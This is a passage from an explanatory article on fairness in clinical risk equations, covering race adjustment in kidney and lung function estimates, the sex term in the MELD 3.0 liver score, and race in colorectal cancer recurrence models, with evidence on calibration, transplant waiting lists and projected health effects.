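The correction widened the difference between the groups' errors from 3.2 to 7.5 and reversed its direction. An auditor who looked only at calibration within groups would prefer the 2009 equation. But the two directions have different consequences. Overestimating a patient's kidney function delays specialist care and a place on the transplant waiting list, while underestimating it may lead doctors to withhold or reduce a drug, or to turn down a willing kidney donor.

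Equations that added cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between the groups. Adding cystatin C improved accuracy more than either keeping or removing race did.

The American transplant network barred the race multiplier from its waiting-time calculations in 2022. In January 2023 it told hospitals to find Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and backdate their waiting time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years, and more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

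That is a large change in real decisions, but it doesn't mean the policy produced 2,800 extra transplants. Some of these patients would have received a kidney anyway, and the policy did not increase the supply. Other candidates moved down the queue as Black candidates moved up. Patients whose doctors never referred them for a transplant, perhaps because their estimated kidney function looked too good, had no waiting time to backdate.

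### Lung function

In a breathing test, a machine measures how much air a patient can blow out and compares it with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for calculating the expected amount also lowered it for Black and Asian patients. A patient who blows out 2.4 litres scores 80% of normal if the expected amount is 3.0 litres, but 92% if an adjustment for race lowers it to 2.6, so the same lungs look healthier. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended equations that use one average for all races.

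Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, used data on about 369,000 people to estimate the effects of the change in the United States. About 12.5 million Americans would move into or out of a category of impaired breathing. Impairment without airway obstruction would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

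Which patients benefit depends on how the result is used. A lower result can lead to a diagnosis or disability pay, but it can also disqualify someone from firefighting or lead a surgeon to decide against removing a lung tumour. Eligibility for certain jobs would change for about 2.3 million people.

The old and new equations ranked people by risk of later illness and death about equally well, with concordance indexes that differed by about 0.01 or less. Ranking accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to choose one over the other, even though they classify millions of people differently. The reclassification figures are projections, and they do not show how many patients received different treatment or whether their health improved.

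### Women on the liver waiting list

The correction to the liver waiting list score added the patient's sex. The score depends partly on creatinine, and women tend to have less muscle than men, so they produce less of it. A woman with the same kidney function and risk of death as a man could therefore get a lower score and a lower place on the list.

*MELD 3.0* (Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues, 2021) gave women an extra 1.33 points. It also added albumin, a protein made by the liver, and lowered the cap on the creatinine value used in the score. The lower cap slightly reduced the advantage of patients with the highest creatinine.

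On stored records, the concordance index rose only from 0.862 to 0.869, but the effect on patients' places in the queue was clearer. Among patients who died waiting, a net 8.8% overall and 14.9% of women moved into a higher band of scores, which would have improved their chance of a transplant. In a simulation of the whole allocation system, deaths on the waiting list fell from 7,850 to 7,788.

The 62 lives saved in the simulation matter, but they are a predicted figure and less than 1% of the deaths. The supply of livers is limited, so a man whose blood tests stay the same can now rank below a woman he used to outrank. Women also tend to be smaller, and extra points don't help when a donor's liver is too large for the patient. Comparing women's transplant rates before and after the new score took effect in July 2023 is a better test than the simulation, provided the comparison accounts for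 other changes in how the network distributes livers.

### Should a score include race?

The liver score now includes sex, while the kidney and lung equations have dropped race. Each change moved a disadvantaged group towards more care, at least for some uses of the score. The presence of a group term such as sex or race is therefore a poor guide to whether a score is fair.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) made an influential case against adjusting for race. They collected examples from several branches of medicine in which an adjustment could direct attention or resources away from Black and other minority patients. Race is a social category that varies between countries and over time, so it is a crude substitute for whatever causes a difference in risk. They proposed that developers ask whether the evidence for an adjustment is strong, whether the difference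 has a plausible cause, and whether using the adjustment would reduce inequality or add to it.

In a 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues attributed differences between racial groups mainly to structural racism, but said that differences between women and men may also reflect physiology. That could justify treating a sex term and a race term differently, although patients still face the risks that come from poor housing or poor care.

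Leaving race out can also make predictions worse for minority patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in a Southern Californian health system. A score that predicts recurrence could help doctors decide which patients to monitor most closely. Without race and ethnicity, the model was less well calibrated for minority groups than for White patients. Its false negative rate was 12.0% for Hispanic patients and 3.1% for White patients.

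Adding race and ethnicity to the model changed the rates of missed cases to 9.2% for Hispanic patients and 7.9% for White patients. The gap almost disappeared, but mostly because the rate for White patients rose by 4.8 percentage points, while the rate for Hispanic patients fell by 2.8. The original rate for Hispanic patients was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0% to 18.6%. The improvement in calibration is a better argument for including race than the narrower gap. Separate models for each group did not help, probably because the groups were too small.

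Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* that patients may gain little from a race term even when it makes a score more accurate. Most patients are far enough from the cut-off that a small change in their score would not change their treatment. Those whose treatment does change are usually close to the cut-off, where the benefit and harm of treatment nearly balance.

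Suppose missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, so the best cut-off for treatment is a 10% risk. If a patient's real risk is 12% but a score without race gives 9%, the patient goes untreated. Counting a needless treatment as a loss of 1, the expected loss from not treating is 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.2, compared with 9 for a patient the drug would have helped. A health system might reasonably accept that expected loss if patients would otherwise distrust the score.

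This reassurance does not apply to scarce treatments, where a patient who narrowly misses the cut-off may lose a great deal. The case is stronger there for using an accurate score and for replacing race with a measure closer to the cause, such as cystatin C in estimates of kidney function.

### Scores, decisions and health

Scores are the easiest thing to improve. Rescaling or multicalibration can bring predicted risks closer to recorded outcomes in many groups with almost no loss of ranking accuracy, as in the emergency department data. Forcing groups to have similar scores or error rates usually reduces accuracy more, because it prevents the model from using some predictive information. All of this evidence depends on the recorded outcome, and most of it comes from the same hospitals that supplied the training data.

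The kidney policy provides the strongest evidence here about decisions. Thousands of people gained waiting time, and many of them later received a transplant, under an equation that was no better calibrated across racial groups than the old one. Hospitals reordered the queue by backdating waiting time as well as by changing the equation. Publishing a better equation alone would have left earlier delays in place.

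The evidence about health is the weakest. Transplants extend lives, but when one patient moves up the queue, another moves down, so counting transplants among those who moved up does not show how many lives the policy saved. The liver simulation estimated deaths across the whole list and found a small reduction. For scores that guide nurses' calls or preventive drugs, health systems could learn more by introducing a corrected score at randomly chosen clinics first. They could then compare illness and deaths in each patient group at those clinics with the same group's at clinics still using the old score.
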